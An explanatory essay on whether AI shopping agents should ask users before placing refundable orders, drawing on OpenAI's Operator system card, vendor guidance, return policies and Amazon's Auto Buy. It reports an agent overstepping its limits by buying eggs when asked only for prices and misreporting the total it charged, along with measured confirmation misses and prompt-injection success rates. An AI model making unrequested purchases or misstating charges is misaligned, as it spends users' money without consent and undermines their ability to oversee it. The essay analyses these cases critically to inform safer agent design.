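# Should an AI agent ask before buying if the purchase can be undone?

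## What it means to undo a purchase

An AI shopping agent is a program that searches for goods or services, fills in the forms and places the order for a user. OpenAI released an early one, Operator, in January 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes agents as AIs that independently carry out tasks users give them. Operator used its own web browser, reading pages from screenshots and clicking and typing as a person would. OpenAI made it part of ChatGPT in July 2025. Other agents order through an interface that the shop's payment company provides.

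Most of such an agent's actions do no harm if they are wrong. It can open the wrong product page, or put the wrong size in the basket, and go back. This changes at the commit step, the action that binds the user to pay, which is usually a click on a button marked "Place order". Many agents stop just before it at a confirmation gate, where they need the user's approval to continue. OpenAI, for instance, designed Operator to ask before submitting an order. The gate takes some of the user's attention and delays the errand until the user answers.

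Many purchases come with recourse, meaning any way of getting the money back after the commit step. Shops accept cancellations and returns, and card issuers reverse some charges. Whether recourse removes the need to ask first depends a good deal on what "undo" means, and people use the word for several different things.

The ambiguity was already there at Operator's launch. *Live 23rd January '25* (2025), a notice on OpenAI's forum, lists Yash Kumar among the presenters. Kumar told Operator to book a table for two at Beretta, a restaurant in San Francisco, at 7 pm. Operator found nothing before 7:45 and stopped to ask. Kumar explained that it does this before taking a step that is "sort of irreversible in this case", and immediately added, "you can cancel a reservation, obviously". GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025), a machine transcript of the demonstration, gives this wording,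 and a second transcript, GoTranscript's *AI Operator Launch* (2025), differs by one word. Kumar then called the booking a "critical action". He was speaking live, so his exact wording doesn't matter much, but it is defensible to call the booking both "sort of irreversible" and possible to cancel.

### One pair of shoes

In a more ordinary purchase, a user asks an agent for size 10 running shoes, and the agent orders size 9 for $80. This is an agent error, because the user authorized the agent to buy but did not want what it bought. The terms below are mostly those of Nike's US shop, with other sellers' terms included where they differ.

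The mistake is easy to fix for the first half hour, because Nike lets customers use a button on the order page to cancel within 30 minutes of ordering. Nike does not allow changes, so the user cannot swap the 9 for a 10 and has to cancel and order again. The cancellation window is set by the seller and varies. In Slovenia, Nike gives 15 minutes. Dr. Scholl's Shoes' *Cancel Your Order* gives one hour but excludes expedited orders and orders to Alaska and Hawaii. It also rules out cancellations between 2 and 4 am Central time, so an agent working overnight could easily find itself unable to cancel. Amazon's *Cancel Items and Orders* allows cancellation until the shipping process starts.

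When the buyer places the order, the shop asks the card issuer (the bank behind the card) for an authorization, which sets aside $80 without paying it to anyone. The shop takes the money in a separate step, called capture. An online hold usually lasts seven days, after which the funds go back to the buyer if the shop has not captured them, according to *Place a hold on a payment method*, documentation from Stripe, a company that processes card payments for online shops. If the shop cancels before capture, it voids the authorization, and there is nothing to refund because no money has moved, as Stripe's *Payment capture strategies* notes.

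The buyer loses the use of $80 for a few days with Nike or up to ten days with Dr. Scholl's. A user who cancels the size 9s and reorders in size 10 may have $160 tied up for part of that time. Card statements do not always distinguish a hold from a completed charge, so the statement may not show whether the cancellation worked.

Nike captures payment when it ships the order, so every cancellation inside its window is a void. But according to Stripe's *Handle orders from agents*, Stripe captures payment for an agent's order immediately after the purchase unless the seller has switched to manual capture, and if the customer then cancels, the seller has to issue a refund. If a seller keeps that default, the chance to void the payment may be gone before the user learns of the order.

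Once the cancellation window closes, the buyer can do very little until the order is delivered. After 30 minutes, Nike's staff cannot cancel the order and the company will not change the address, though the buyer can ask the carrier to redirect the parcel once it ships. Amazon lets its British customers request a cancellation after dispatch or refuse the parcel at the door.

Once the shoes arrive, the return policy applies. Nike accepts most returns for any reason within 60 days. Members of its free loyalty scheme return items free, while guests pay the postage. An agent that checks out as a guest to avoid signing in therefore makes the return more expensive, probably without anyone noticing. In Australia, Nike deducts A$9.95 from a guest's refund, so a guest who returns an A$80 pair gets back A$70.05. Nike inspects the shoes before refunding them. Nike's *Where Is My Refund?* lists one to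 three business days for processing and then up to ten more for the money to show up on a card, which makes about two weeks from the day the parcel gets back. In Ireland, according to Nike's *Where is my refund?*, the company refunds the original delivery fee if the customer sends the whole order back, but not if the customer takes it to a shop. The seller writes all these terms, and Nike reserves the right to limit returns for any reason.

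As a last step, a buyer who can't resolve the problem with the seller can dispute the charge with the card issuer. If the issuer reverses the charge through the card network, the reversal is called a chargeback. In *How can I get a refund on a product or service*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer finance in the United States, advises buyers to try the seller first. For a billing error, one of a list of faults that the issuer must investigate, the buyer should send notice within 60 days of the charge appearing on the statement. The issuer decides the dispute under rules that neither the buyer nor the seller wrote, and a buyer who loses gets none of the $80 back.

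### Five things "reversible" can mean

The shoe order involved most of the remedies people mean when they call a purchase reversible. These remedies have different grounds.

| Meaning | What it rests on | Who controls it | What the buyer may not get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling off the order | The shop's cancellation window | The buyer, for as long as the seller allows | Use of the held funds for some days |
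| Withdrawing by legal right | Statute: in the EU, 14 days and no reason needed | The law, where the right applies | Often the return postage |
| Returning under shop policy | The seller's own promise | The seller | Postage, time, sometimes the delivery fee |
| Getting a refund for a seller's failure | Non-delivery, a defect or the wrong item | The seller at first, with the law behind the buyer | The time it takes to show the fault |
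| Winning a card dispute | Grounds in law and in card-network rules | The card issuer | The full price, if the dispute fails |

An American buyer of the size 9 shoes is probably left with only two of the five remedies in the table, the cancellation window and the return policy, and the seller sets the terms of both. The shop sent what was ordered, on time and in good condition, so the buyer has no seller's failure to complain of. A card dispute looks doubtful for the same reason. The CFPB's examples are a defective product, a product that is not what the buyer ordered, and one that never came, but the agent did order size 9, even if the user didn't want it. The right of withdrawal would fit the case well, since the buyer need not give a reason, but it belongs to EU consumers.

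When someone says a purchase can be undone, it matters a lot which remedy they mean. Refunds for a seller's failure and card disputes exist mainly to protect buyers from bad sellers and thieves, but when an agent makes a mistake, the seller has usually done nothing wrong.

### Restoring and compensating

If the return goes smoothly and the user gets all $80 back, they have undone the purchase in one sense, but things are not exactly as they were before.

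Computer scientists ran into this problem with databases in the 1980s. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed breaking long transactions into a series of shorter ones, with compensating transactions to amend the result if the series stopped partway. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) explained how compensation differs from ordinary undo. Ordinary undo restores every value to what it was before. If another transaction has already read the new values and acted on them, the system has to undo that transaction too, along with any that relied on it. Compensation keeps the later work and runs a new transaction that brings the database to a consistent state, which may differ from the original one.

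When a customer returns goods, the original sale may have already prompted the shop to reorder stock from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list. The return does not automatically reverse either of these, and the shop's policy determines whether the customer gets their money back or store credit.

They also have a test that carries over well to shopping, which is to compare the outcome after compensation with the outcome if the original transaction had never happened. For a Nike member who returns the shoes, the difference includes a trip to a UPS store and some weeks without the $80. Nike also records returns, even free ones, in a database it uses to decide whether to authorize further returns. The user still has no shoes in size 10, and that size may have sold out in the meantime.

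*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. It calls an action restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A shoe order fails the last condition as soon as Nike receives it, even if the user has 29 minutes left to cancel. The order can still be compensable, which means that a known further action gets the user to an equivalent state that they accept, at a bounded cost that they can know beforehand. An order that can be returned free within 60 days is a nearly perfect example.

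Waghmare and Sufi warn, though, that a refund doesn't by itself mean the consequences are bounded. If the user needed the shoes for a race on Saturday, a refund covers the price of the shoes but not the consequences for the race.

These categories may be hard to apply consistently. Sufi rated 148 tools that agents can call, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. The ratings matched the two authors' draft labels in only 75 cases and were more severe in 67. One reviewer with an AI assistant is weak evidence of how other people would rate the tools. The reasons for the mismatches included different assumptions about who outside had seen the change and who could reverse it, and those same questions make a purchase hard to classify.

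Other papers draw the line between reversible and irreversible actions elsewhere. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts completed financial settlements as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) limits the term to actions that can't be compensated for, or can be only at a prohibitive cost, which would presumably exclude a refundable order. A captured payment stays made even after a refund, which is a second payment in the opposite direction, weeks later and perhaps minus the postage. The papers disagree less than they seem to, because the first classification fits the original payment alone and the second fits the buyer's position after both payments.

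The buyer's position seems the better guide to whether an agent should have asked. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) takes the same view of agents in general and recommends describing undo by its consequences, since a command's effects may remain after the command is cancelled.

Under that approach, Kumar's restaurant booking counts as compensable at little cost, since nobody in the demonstration mentioned a deposit. But by the time Kumar had approved the 7:45 table and Operator had gone to book it, someone else had taken it, and Kumar settled for trying 8:15. If Operator had booked the wrong table without asking, a free cancellation would not have brought back the right one. However, Kumar may have lost the 7:45 table because Operator paused to ask.

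## The case for confirming every purchase

The simplest policy is for the agent to ask before placing any order, however generous the seller's return policy. People who favor this can accept that purchases can usually be undone, but they argue that answering a question beforehand takes much less effort. Once the order is placed, the shop has an order to pack and the card issuer is holding money, so a user who wants to cancel has to deal with at least one of them.

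Suppose the user needs 15 seconds to read and answer the question, and an hour to deal with a wrong pair of shoes (repacking them, going to the UPS store, checking that the refund arrives and ordering again). Asking then saves time overall if the agent gets more than one order in 240 wrong. These durations are guesses. If the return takes only ten minutes, the threshold is one in 40. If users overlook half of the mistakes that the question would let them catch, both thresholds double.

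The calculation leaves out the delay while the agent waits for an answer, which may have lost Kumar his 7:45 table. It also leaves out the harms that a refund doesn't cover, like having no shoes for Saturday's race, and the chance that no refund comes. For most shopping, including these factors would probably favor asking, since few orders are as urgent as a restaurant table on a busy evening.

A second argument is that a purchase is a contract, and arguably the user should decide whether to enter into it. On this view, the case for asking is just as strong when the purchase can be undone easily and at no cost. But the argument is much weaker when the user has requested the purchase. Someone who tells an agent to buy size 10 running shoes for under $100 has already decided to buy, so asking at checkout is mainly a way to check that the agent understood.

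### OpenAI's original rule

The founding statement of this view is OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a document describing the model's risks and the safeguards against them. OpenAI sorted the tasks users might set, and the actions within each task, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome.

In OpenAI's worked example, the agent searches for a pair of shoes, goes to the checkout page and completes the purchase. OpenAI wrote that buying the wrong pair could "inconvenience and frustrate the user", and that it created a policy requiring safeguards for actions like this one. The example doesn't mention returns, and OpenAI didn't say the purchase was easy to reverse, though people sometimes summarize it that way. Later in the card, OpenAI noted that a wrong product would cause the user some financial loss "or at least" take some time to undo. It therefore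 counted the time spent undoing a purchase as part of the harm.

OpenAI wrote its rule for Operator by category and gave no formula for combining harm with ease of reversal. Operator should ask before making financial transactions, sending emails or deleting calendar events, and should refuse some tasks outright, such as trading stocks. It should ask before a purchase whether or not the shop accepts returns.

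An unofficial copy of Operator's instructions, *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, fits this account. It is dated 24 January 2025, the day after Operator launched. Under these instructions, Operator asks before submitting a purchase but not before adding items to a cart. If the copy is genuine, OpenAI meant Operator to ask for approval once during an ordinary order, just before submitting it.

An agent that confirms every purchase doesn't have to work out whether it could undo one, which can be difficult. An agent that asks only about irreversible purchases would have to notice, for example, that Dr. Scholl's doesn't handle cancellations overnight. If it mistook a final purchase for a reversible one, it would skip the question when the user most needed it.

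To see how often Operator made mistakes, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. OpenAI described the other five as "to some degree, irreversible or possibly severe":

- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases of removing email labels in bulk by mistake
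- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food delivery order

This list mixes two problems. A user can correct a medication reminder in seconds, but they may not notice it's wrong until they have missed a dose. The food order is closer to irreversible, because even a full refund doesn't get the user the right dinner.

The test is weak evidence about purchases. Only one of the five serious errors was a purchase, and OpenAI didn't itemize the other eight errors, so some of them may have been purchases that someone undid in minutes. A hundred prompts is a small sample, and the model dates from January 2025. Current agents presumably make fewer mistakes, but even a tenth of the test's 13% error rate would be above the one-in-240 threshold calculated above. If returns took ten minutes instead of an hour, the threshold would rise above that lower error rate, and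 the case for asking would rest on the harms that a refund doesn't cover.

OpenAI reported that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by approximately 90%, but did not explain how it measured this. It separately tested the confirmations, with the safeguards on, using 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. If all 607 tasks needed confirmation and the categories were of equal size, Operator went ahead without asking in about 49 of them.

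Recall doesn't measure how many unnecessary questions Operator asked, since an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. The average could also hide a category in which Operator did much worse. And Operator gets credit for asking even if its question describes the order incorrectly.

The card also has evidence of prompt injection, which is another reason to ask. In these attacks, text on a web page or in an email gives the agent instructions that the user never gave. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 such attacks, chosen because older versions had been vulnerable to them. Of these, 23% succeeded, compared with 62% when Operator had no safeguards. An attacker could use this technique to make an agent buy from a fraudulent shop, which is unlikely to honor its return policy. If the agent asks first, the user can see the unfamiliar shop's name in the confirmation and say no.

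### A dozen eggs for $31.43

About two weeks after its launch, Operator made a purchase without asking first during a test by Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler. He describes the test in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. He also logged it in to his grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler replied that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator moved on to Instacart, another delivery service, and Fowler walked away from his computer.

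A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase on Instacart. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for more than twice the Mercato price, and the extra charges cost more than the eggs. It reported the purchase afterwards in its own window, but gave the total as $19.68 instead of $31.43. The eggs were delivered. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, an entry in a public collection of harms involving AI, dates the purchase to 7 February 2025.

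Neither Fowler's column nor the database entry mentions a refund. How much he could have recovered depended on Instacart's terms and how quickly he acted. If he had cancelled before anyone started on the order, he might have owed nothing. After delivery, he would have faced a different difficulty in recovering each part of the charge.

| Part of the charge | Amount | Likely difficulty after delivery |
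|---|---|---|
| Eggs | $13.19 | They are fresh food, and the shop supplied what Operator ordered |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 | Someone has already made the delivery |
| Service fees | $4.00 | Instacart has already handled the order |
| Tip | $3.00 | It is meant for a worker who did the job properly |
| Priority fee | $3.00 | It paid for speed, which nobody can return |
| Bag fee | $0.25 | The bag came with the eggs |

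Even a shop willing to take back the eggs would therefore have refunded only 42% of the charge. The EU right of withdrawal wouldn't have helped a European buyer much either, since it excludes perishable food. Fowler's best argument for a refund would probably have been that he never agreed to buy anything, unlike the user in the size 9 shoes case, who did want the agent to place an order.

The egg purchase is good evidence for asking first. Fowler wanted prices, so a single question at checkout would almost certainly have prevented the purchase. The loss was small, but most of the money paid for services that had already been performed, and a refund policy designed for returned goods does little to recover that.

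The case is also evidence that a gate can fail. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". Occasional misses are roughly what one would expect from 92% recall. The deeper problem is that OpenAI relied on the same model to do the shopping and to decide when to ask. If a model misreads a request for prices as a request to buy, it might also conclude that it already has permission. OpenAI also mentioned better detection of "ambiguous scenarios". Fowler's remark about adding more eggs may have created one, but nobody has published an explanation of the failure.

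If Fowler had wanted the eggs and Operator had asked him to approve its incorrect total of $19.68, he would have agreed to a price $11.75 below the real one. Fowler suspected that Instacart's checkout screen had obscured some of the fees. When Operator looked for a cheaper internet plan, it missed a minus sign and told him about a plan for $13 a month when the page offered one for $13 less than he was paying. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, it got the total right and found that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. A confirmation that itemizes the charge therefore seems much safer than one that gives only the agent's summary.

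### What developers require now

OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator in May 2025. According to an addendum to the system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025), the new version scored 94% on the same confirmation test and asked before every financial transaction in it. The result for financial transactions is the most relevant to shopping, but OpenAI didn't say how many there were. If the 607 tasks were spread evenly over the 20 categories, there were about 30, and a model that fails almost 10% of the time could still get a perfect score on 30 tasks.

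In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent expanded on Operator's controls. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told Sherwood News that the company had trained the agent to ask explicitly for permission before tasks with real-world consequences, such as online purchases.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also let other companies build agents on their models, and publish guidance on when those agents should ask. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Computer use* is the most detailed. Under this guide, users can approve some actions in their original request, such as logging in to a site or uploading files, but must approve financial transactions at the moment they happen. An agent following it would therefore ask about the running shoes even if the user had specified the pair, the size and the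 price.

A later version of OpenAI's guide tells developers to let the user decide on purchases. It lists purchases with sending data and making destructive changes, followed by "other actions that are hard to reverse". The word "other" implies that OpenAI considers purchases in general hard to reverse. That's questionable for shoes with a 60-day return policy, but treating all purchases alike means the developer doesn't have to distinguish the shoes from a non-refundable ticket.

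Google builds a similar rule into its Gemini models. A safety system can allow or block each action the model proposes, or require the user's confirmation, and one of its policies covers payments and retail checkout. Google also supplies sample instructions that require the agent to ask before "completing any purchase" and describe clicking "Confirm Purchase" as a final, irreversible action. Developers can switch off some of the built-in policies, but Google warns that the model may still ask for confirmation.

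Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises developers in *Computer use tool* to have a human confirm decisions with meaningful real-world consequences, and any task that requires "affirmative consent". Its examples are accepting cookies, agreeing to terms of service and completing financial transactions. An earlier version, *Computer use (beta)*, used almost the same wording. Users can usually change their cookie settings later, so the advice can't rest on irreversibility alone. It is closer to the argument that a contract is the user's decision.

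| Guidance | Rule for purchases | Reason it offers | Who supplies the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for Operator | Ask before completing one | Potential harm and ease of reversal | OpenAI, by training the model |
| OpenAI, for developers | Ask immediately before a financial transaction | Purchases are hard to reverse | The developer |
| Google | Block the action or ask at retail checkout | The final click is irreversible | Google's safety system, with a prompt built by the developer |
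| Anthropic | Have a human confirm financial transactions | The user's consent | The developer, if they take the advice |

All of these rules apply to purchases in general, with no exception for refundable orders. But most of them are instructions or advice to developers, so they don't show how often finished products ask before buying.

Training alone is a weak way to make an agent ask before it buys. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude to avoid investment transactions but tells users that its guardrails "aren't absolute". The alternative is to enforce confirmation with ordinary software. The developer's program carries out the clicks that the model proposes, so it can hold back a purchase until the user approves it.

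Claude can propose several actions at once, and Anthropic tells developers to check before each one, because a single batch can complete a multistep task. If the program running the agent asked the user only between batches, the agent could fill in the form and place the order before the user saw anything. A web page can also change while the agent waits for approval. In one of OpenAI's code examples, the program checks again, just before clicking, that the approved button is still in the same place. For a purchase, the program should presumably also recheck the price and the item.

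Google's sample code illustrates a more mundane risk. It has a placeholder where the developer should ask the user for confirmation, but as written it prints an explanation and then returns "CONTINUE". If a developer forgot to replace it, the code would approve every purchase without asking the user.

### Approving without reading

The main objection to asking every time is that people stop reading questions they see constantly. A user who has approved fifty correct orders may approve the fifty-first without checking the size. The question then takes up time without preventing the mistake, and it could leave the user worse off, since the seller can point out that they approved the order.

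This objection is a serious one, because the value of a gate depends on two things multiplied together:

share of mistakes stopped = share of mistakes the agent asks about × share of those the user catches

A gate with 92% recall can stop 90% of mistakes only if users catch about 98% of the mistakes it shows them. If they catch half, the gate stops 46%. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI took its two figures from different tests and may have weighted the risk by severity. Still, confirmations seem unlikely to reduce the risk by 90% if users are inattentive, and OpenAI's card has no data on how carefully people read the prompts. An agent that asks before every transaction has the same problem, because the result then depends entirely on the user.

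Interruptions do annoy users. Fowler considered the constant pauses for information one of Operator's biggest limitations. But Futurism quoted another user who was bothered when Operator "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". These complaints are about Operator's questions in general, and don't show whether people approve purchases without reading.

The best reply to the objection is that purchases cause only a small part of the problem. Under Google's sample instructions, an agent buying shoes could have to ask about the cookie banner, logging in, the terms of service and then the purchase. A CAPTCHA would add a fifth question. The only question about money comes last, when the user has got used to saying yes. Developers who applied OpenAI's guide mechanically could produce something similar, because it counts typing an address or card number into a form as transmitting sensitive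 data, which needs approval unless the user has already approved it.

OpenAI advises developers to avoid this by doing as much of the task as possible before asking, and by grouping well-defined risky actions that are about to happen into one confirmation. It also advises them to explain the action and its risk in each confirmation. For the shoes, this could mean a single question that gives the size, the total, the delivery address and the card. If the agent only asked "Place this order for $80?", the user couldn't catch the mistake in the size. Asking fewer other questions seems a better first response to inattention than dropping the purchase confirmation.

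The case for confirming every purchase is weakest for routine orders, because the agent is less likely to misunderstand a familiar order and the user is less likely to notice if it does. Someone who has an agent buy the same groceries every week will see nearly the same list each time and will probably start approving it out of habit, even if the confirmation is well designed.

A stricter option is to have the user place the order. In the Instacart app that OpenAI later added to ChatGPT, the software assembles a cart, and the user reviews it, checks out and pays. The software therefore can't complete a purchase on its own, as Operator did with the eggs. But people can also click through a checkout page without reading it, and the user has to come back to finish every order, including the correct ones.

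## The case for buying first and undoing later

Instead of asking first, the agent can place the order and immediately send the user a notice with a cancel button. People who favor this point out that buyers can cancel or return most retail orders. They argue that a notice with a working cancel button therefore protects the user as well as asking first does, and that the agent can finish its work while the user is asleep or in a meeting.

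Buying first may even be safer when something is scarce. If Operator had booked the 7:45 table at Beretta and then told Kumar, he could have kept it or cancelled it. Free cancellation lets the user hold a good offer while deciding whether to keep it. The restaurant bears the risk, since it might turn other diners away from a table that Kumar then gives up.

An undated essay on the website of TinyFish, a technology company, argues that price is a poor guide to which actions need a human. The essay, which mentions events of July 2026, compares a $4,000 hotel booking that can be canceled free until Thursday with a $4 automated reply that confirms availability to the wrong vendor, and concludes that the booking is more reversible. In its other example, someone who books a flight directly with an airline has 24 hours to cancel without penalty, at any fare, if departure is more than a week away.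 Gmail, by comparison, gives at most 30 seconds to unsend a message.

The hotel comparison seems right, but only until Thursday. A user who learns of a wrong booking on Friday could lose up to $4,000. If one wrong booking in 100 were discovered that late, the average loss per wrong booking could be as high as $40, even though each booking was free to cancel when the agent made it. TinyFish also doesn't go as far as saying that agents should buy without asking. Its main concern is whether the person who started the agent understood which of its actions they couldn't undo.

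### Checking after the fact

The same idea appeared in research on AI agents before Operator existed. *GoEX* (2024) proposed a runtime, meaning the software that carries out a model's actions, in which users check what an action did after it has run instead of approving it beforehand. The paper called this "post-facto LLM validation". The approach relied on an undo function and on "damage confinement", which limits how much harm an action can do. For a shopping agent, the nearest equivalents are a cancel button and a spending cap.

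Later researchers have worked on deciding which actions qualify for undo, as Waghmare and Sufi did with their restorable and compensable categories. There is less public evidence of working undo systems. *When Agents Act Unwatched* reports an audit of 63 papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed how agents use tools and 37 clearly showed monitoring records, but only two clearly showed recovery from a wrong action. The sample isn't representative, and developers may have recovery systems they don't describe in public. Still, the audit suggests that developers have written much more about recording what an agent did than about reversing it.

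The paper also objects that a checkpoint after payment "records consent too late". That seems too strong for an order the user can still cancel for free. If the notice arrives while the shoes are still in the warehouse, the user can stop the delivery and get the money back. The objection is much stronger once the cancellation window has closed.

### Amazon's Auto Buy

Amazon has built a shopping feature along these lines. In a November 2025 press release, *It's the Season for Savings*, the company said customers could tell Rufus, its shopping assistant, to "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off". Rufus would check every 30 minutes and buy them when the price reached the target. Amazon renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping in May 2026 and kept the feature.

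The user approves the price before Rufus buys anything. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* describes the steps: the user opens the product's page, asks Rufus to buy at a certain price, confirms the price and ticks a box labelled "Auto Buy". A user who leaves the box empty can still get a price alert and decide then, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, so Amazon offers both options on the same screen.

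Once the customer has ticked the box, the assistant doesn't ask again before buying. When the price reaches the target, it places the order using the customer's default payment method and address. Amazon then sends a notification, and the customer has 24 hours to cancel for free. The request stays active for six months unless the customer cancels it first.

A 24-hour cancellation window is much longer than the roughly thirty minutes Amazon gives British customers to cancel an ordinary order. But the fine print that Modern Retail saw gave users "24 hours to cancel before it ships", which could mean either that Amazon holds the parcel for a day or that users lose the chance to cancel if it ships sooner.

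Amazon says Auto Buy is only for members of Prime, its paid subscription, but its announcements don't list excluded products. Volvoikar's *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop* (2026) reports that it works only on items shipped from Amazon's own warehouses. This probably makes the cancel button more reliable, because Amazon doesn't need another company to stop the parcel. Cobalt_Blue_FF's post *Amazon* (2026), on the bargain forum Slickdeals, lists other limits: one unit and one active request per item, and 200 active requests in total. Coupons don't apply, so an attentive shopper could sometimes pay less by buying manually.

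Auto Buy is weaker evidence for buying first than it looks, because the user has already chosen the product and the highest price, so the assistant has little chance to order the wrong size. The more likely problem is that the user's circumstances change during the six months. The user might buy the headphones elsewhere and forget the request, or move without updating their default address.

Amazon is more cautious when its assistant chooses the products. With Scheduled Actions, a customer can ask the assistant to find healthy snacks for their children every month. The assistant then either notifies the customer or adds the snacks to the cart, and the customer reviews them and checks out. An older Amazon help page, filed as a court exhibit, describes a similar precaution for voice orders. Alexa looked for an item in the customer's order history, gave its name and price, and asked the customer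 to confirm or cancel, even though physical products came with free returns. Amazon seems to skip this confirmation mainly when there is little room for misunderstanding.

### What has to go right

Telling the user after a purchase can replace asking beforehand only if the user notices a mistake in time, the seller accepts the cancellation, and undoing the order costs little. The agent also mustn't repeat the mistake across many orders.

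Whether the seller accepts a cancellation depends partly on who ships the goods. Amazon lets businesses that ship their own orders set a "Buyer Auto-Cancellation Window", during which a buyer's cancellation goes through automatically. The window can last from 30 minutes to 72 hours, according to ShippingPilot's *Amazon Fulfillment by Merchant Auto-Cancellation Feature*, a help page from a company that fulfills orders for sellers. Once an order is in fulfillment, Amazon requires the seller's approval to cancel it.

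Sellers have a reason to keep these cancellation windows short. ShippingPilot holds each order until the window closes, so a seller who gives buyers three days to cancel also makes every buyer wait three days for dispatch. One seller of customized goods complained to Amazon that even a 30-minute delay would leave less time to meet a 2 pm shipping cutoff. A window long enough for someone whose agent shops overnight could slow deliveries for everyone else.

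A payment service may not be able to undo a purchase. Amazon Pay, which customers use to pay other shops through their Amazon accounts, can't cancel or refund an order. It directs the buyer to the shop, which may have sent the goods by then.

Cancelling in time is usually easy. Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+* lists "Cancel my order" among the spoken commands the assistant accepts, so undoing an order can take as little effort as placing it. But a British customer who cancels the wrong order can't have it reinstated, so they could lose a sale price. After dispatch, the user may have to pay for a return.

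Auto Buy also has a drawback that cancellation doesn't undo, because users reveal how much they are willing to pay when they set a target price. Doctor of Credit's *Amazon Launches Auto Buy Feature (Auto Buy When Item Hits Set Price)* speculates that Amazon could let sellers fill every request above $40 without lowering the price on the product page. If that happened, users would pay whatever they had said they would accept, and the notice would look normal.

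Repeated mistakes are harder to deal with than single ones, since an agent can place many orders before the user reads the first notice. This is more likely during sales, when many prices drop at once. If a user has 20 requests for $50 items and all of them reach their target prices on Black Friday, the assistant spends $1,000. If the default address is out of date, every parcel goes to the wrong place, and the user has 24 hours to make up to 20 cancellations.

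When an agent makes a mistake with a subscription, the charge repeats automatically. Ergomania, a design agency, gives the hypothetical example of a business owner whose agent manages software subscriptions. The agent misreads a vague instruction and moves the business from a €15 monthly plan to a €150 one, which adds €135 to the bill every month until someone catches the mistake. The owner notices the charge 30 days later.

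### Noticing in time

The condition most likely to fail is that the user notices the purchase, because an agent that doesn't ask first skips the step where the user would have learned about it. An agent that asks at checkout can't buy anything until the user responds, but if it buys first and only sends a notice, the order ships even if the user misses the notice.

This creates a conflict within the view, because an agent that works unattended is most useful when the user isn't paying attention. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly argues that reducing supervision of agents in general moves the work of checking elsewhere rather than removing it. If an agent buys from Nike at 2 am, the user has only until 2:30 to cancel, and is probably asleep.

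The formula for confirmations in the previous section needs two more factors when the agent sends a notice instead:

share of mistakes undone = share of notices sent × share the user sees in time × share of those the user recognizes as mistakes × share of cancellations that succeed

The next table compares the two methods using invented figures. It assumes that the user recognizes 80% of the mistakes they see, that every order triggers a notice, and that 95% of cancellations succeed.

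| Method | Share of messages the user sees in time | Share of mistakes stopped or cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Question before every purchase | 100%, because the agent waits | 80% |
| Question in 92% of cases, as in OpenAI's first test of Operator | 100% of the questions asked | 74% |
| Notice with a 24-hour window | 90% | 68% |
| Notice with a 30-minute window | 30% | 23% |

A notice with a full day to cancel does nearly as well as a gate that sometimes fails, but one with half an hour does much worse. The table slightly understates how well notices work, because a user who misses the window may still be able to return the goods, though with more trouble and perhaps some expense. But it may also overstate how well they work, because users probably read a question they have to answer more carefully than a message they can swipe away.

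Notices have one advantage in reliability. Ordinary software can send one whenever an order goes through, without relying on the model's judgment about whether to alert the user. Fowler learned about the eggs through an alert from his credit card app, which didn't depend on Operator.

Buying first saves less effort than it appears to, because to catch a mistake such as the wrong size of shoe, the user has to read the purchase notice as carefully as they would have read the question. But they don't have to reply when the order is correct, and the agent doesn't have to wait. They can also read ten notices together in the evening, as long as the cancellation windows are still open.

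Even a user who reads the purchase notice carefully would miss some mistakes. TinyFish describes a case where the product works and matches its description, but is a worse choice than one the agent found and never showed the user. Neither a notice after the purchase nor a question at checkout reveals this mistake if it shows only the chosen product, so the mistake isn't a reason to prefer asking.

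Auto Buy could in principle show how often people notice in time. Amazon says customers save an average of 20% per purchase, but it doesn't say alongside that figure how many cancel or how many regret an order after the 24 hours are up. A low cancellation rate would also be ambiguous, because people might have wanted what they got or might not have read the notice.

### Notices, delays and spending caps

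Defenders of buying first can answer much of this with better design, most simply by making the notice harder to miss. An earlier Alexa feature, described in Amazon's *Try these new convenient ways to shop with Alexa*, bought an item when a deal went live, then sent an app notification and an email with the order details. A shopping agent could add the cancellation deadline and send a reminder shortly before it. But users may learn to ignore these messages, just as they learn to approve requests without reading them, and more reminders would probably make this worse.

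The agent can also delay the order. It fills the basket and tells the user that it will buy the shoes in two hours unless they object. Gmail's unsend feature works similarly. TinyFish points out that the 30 seconds are for stopping a message's delivery, not for retrieving it after it arrives. Until the agent submits the order, the user can call it off without the seller's permission, and the card issuer isn't holding any money, so this works even for goods that the seller won't take back.

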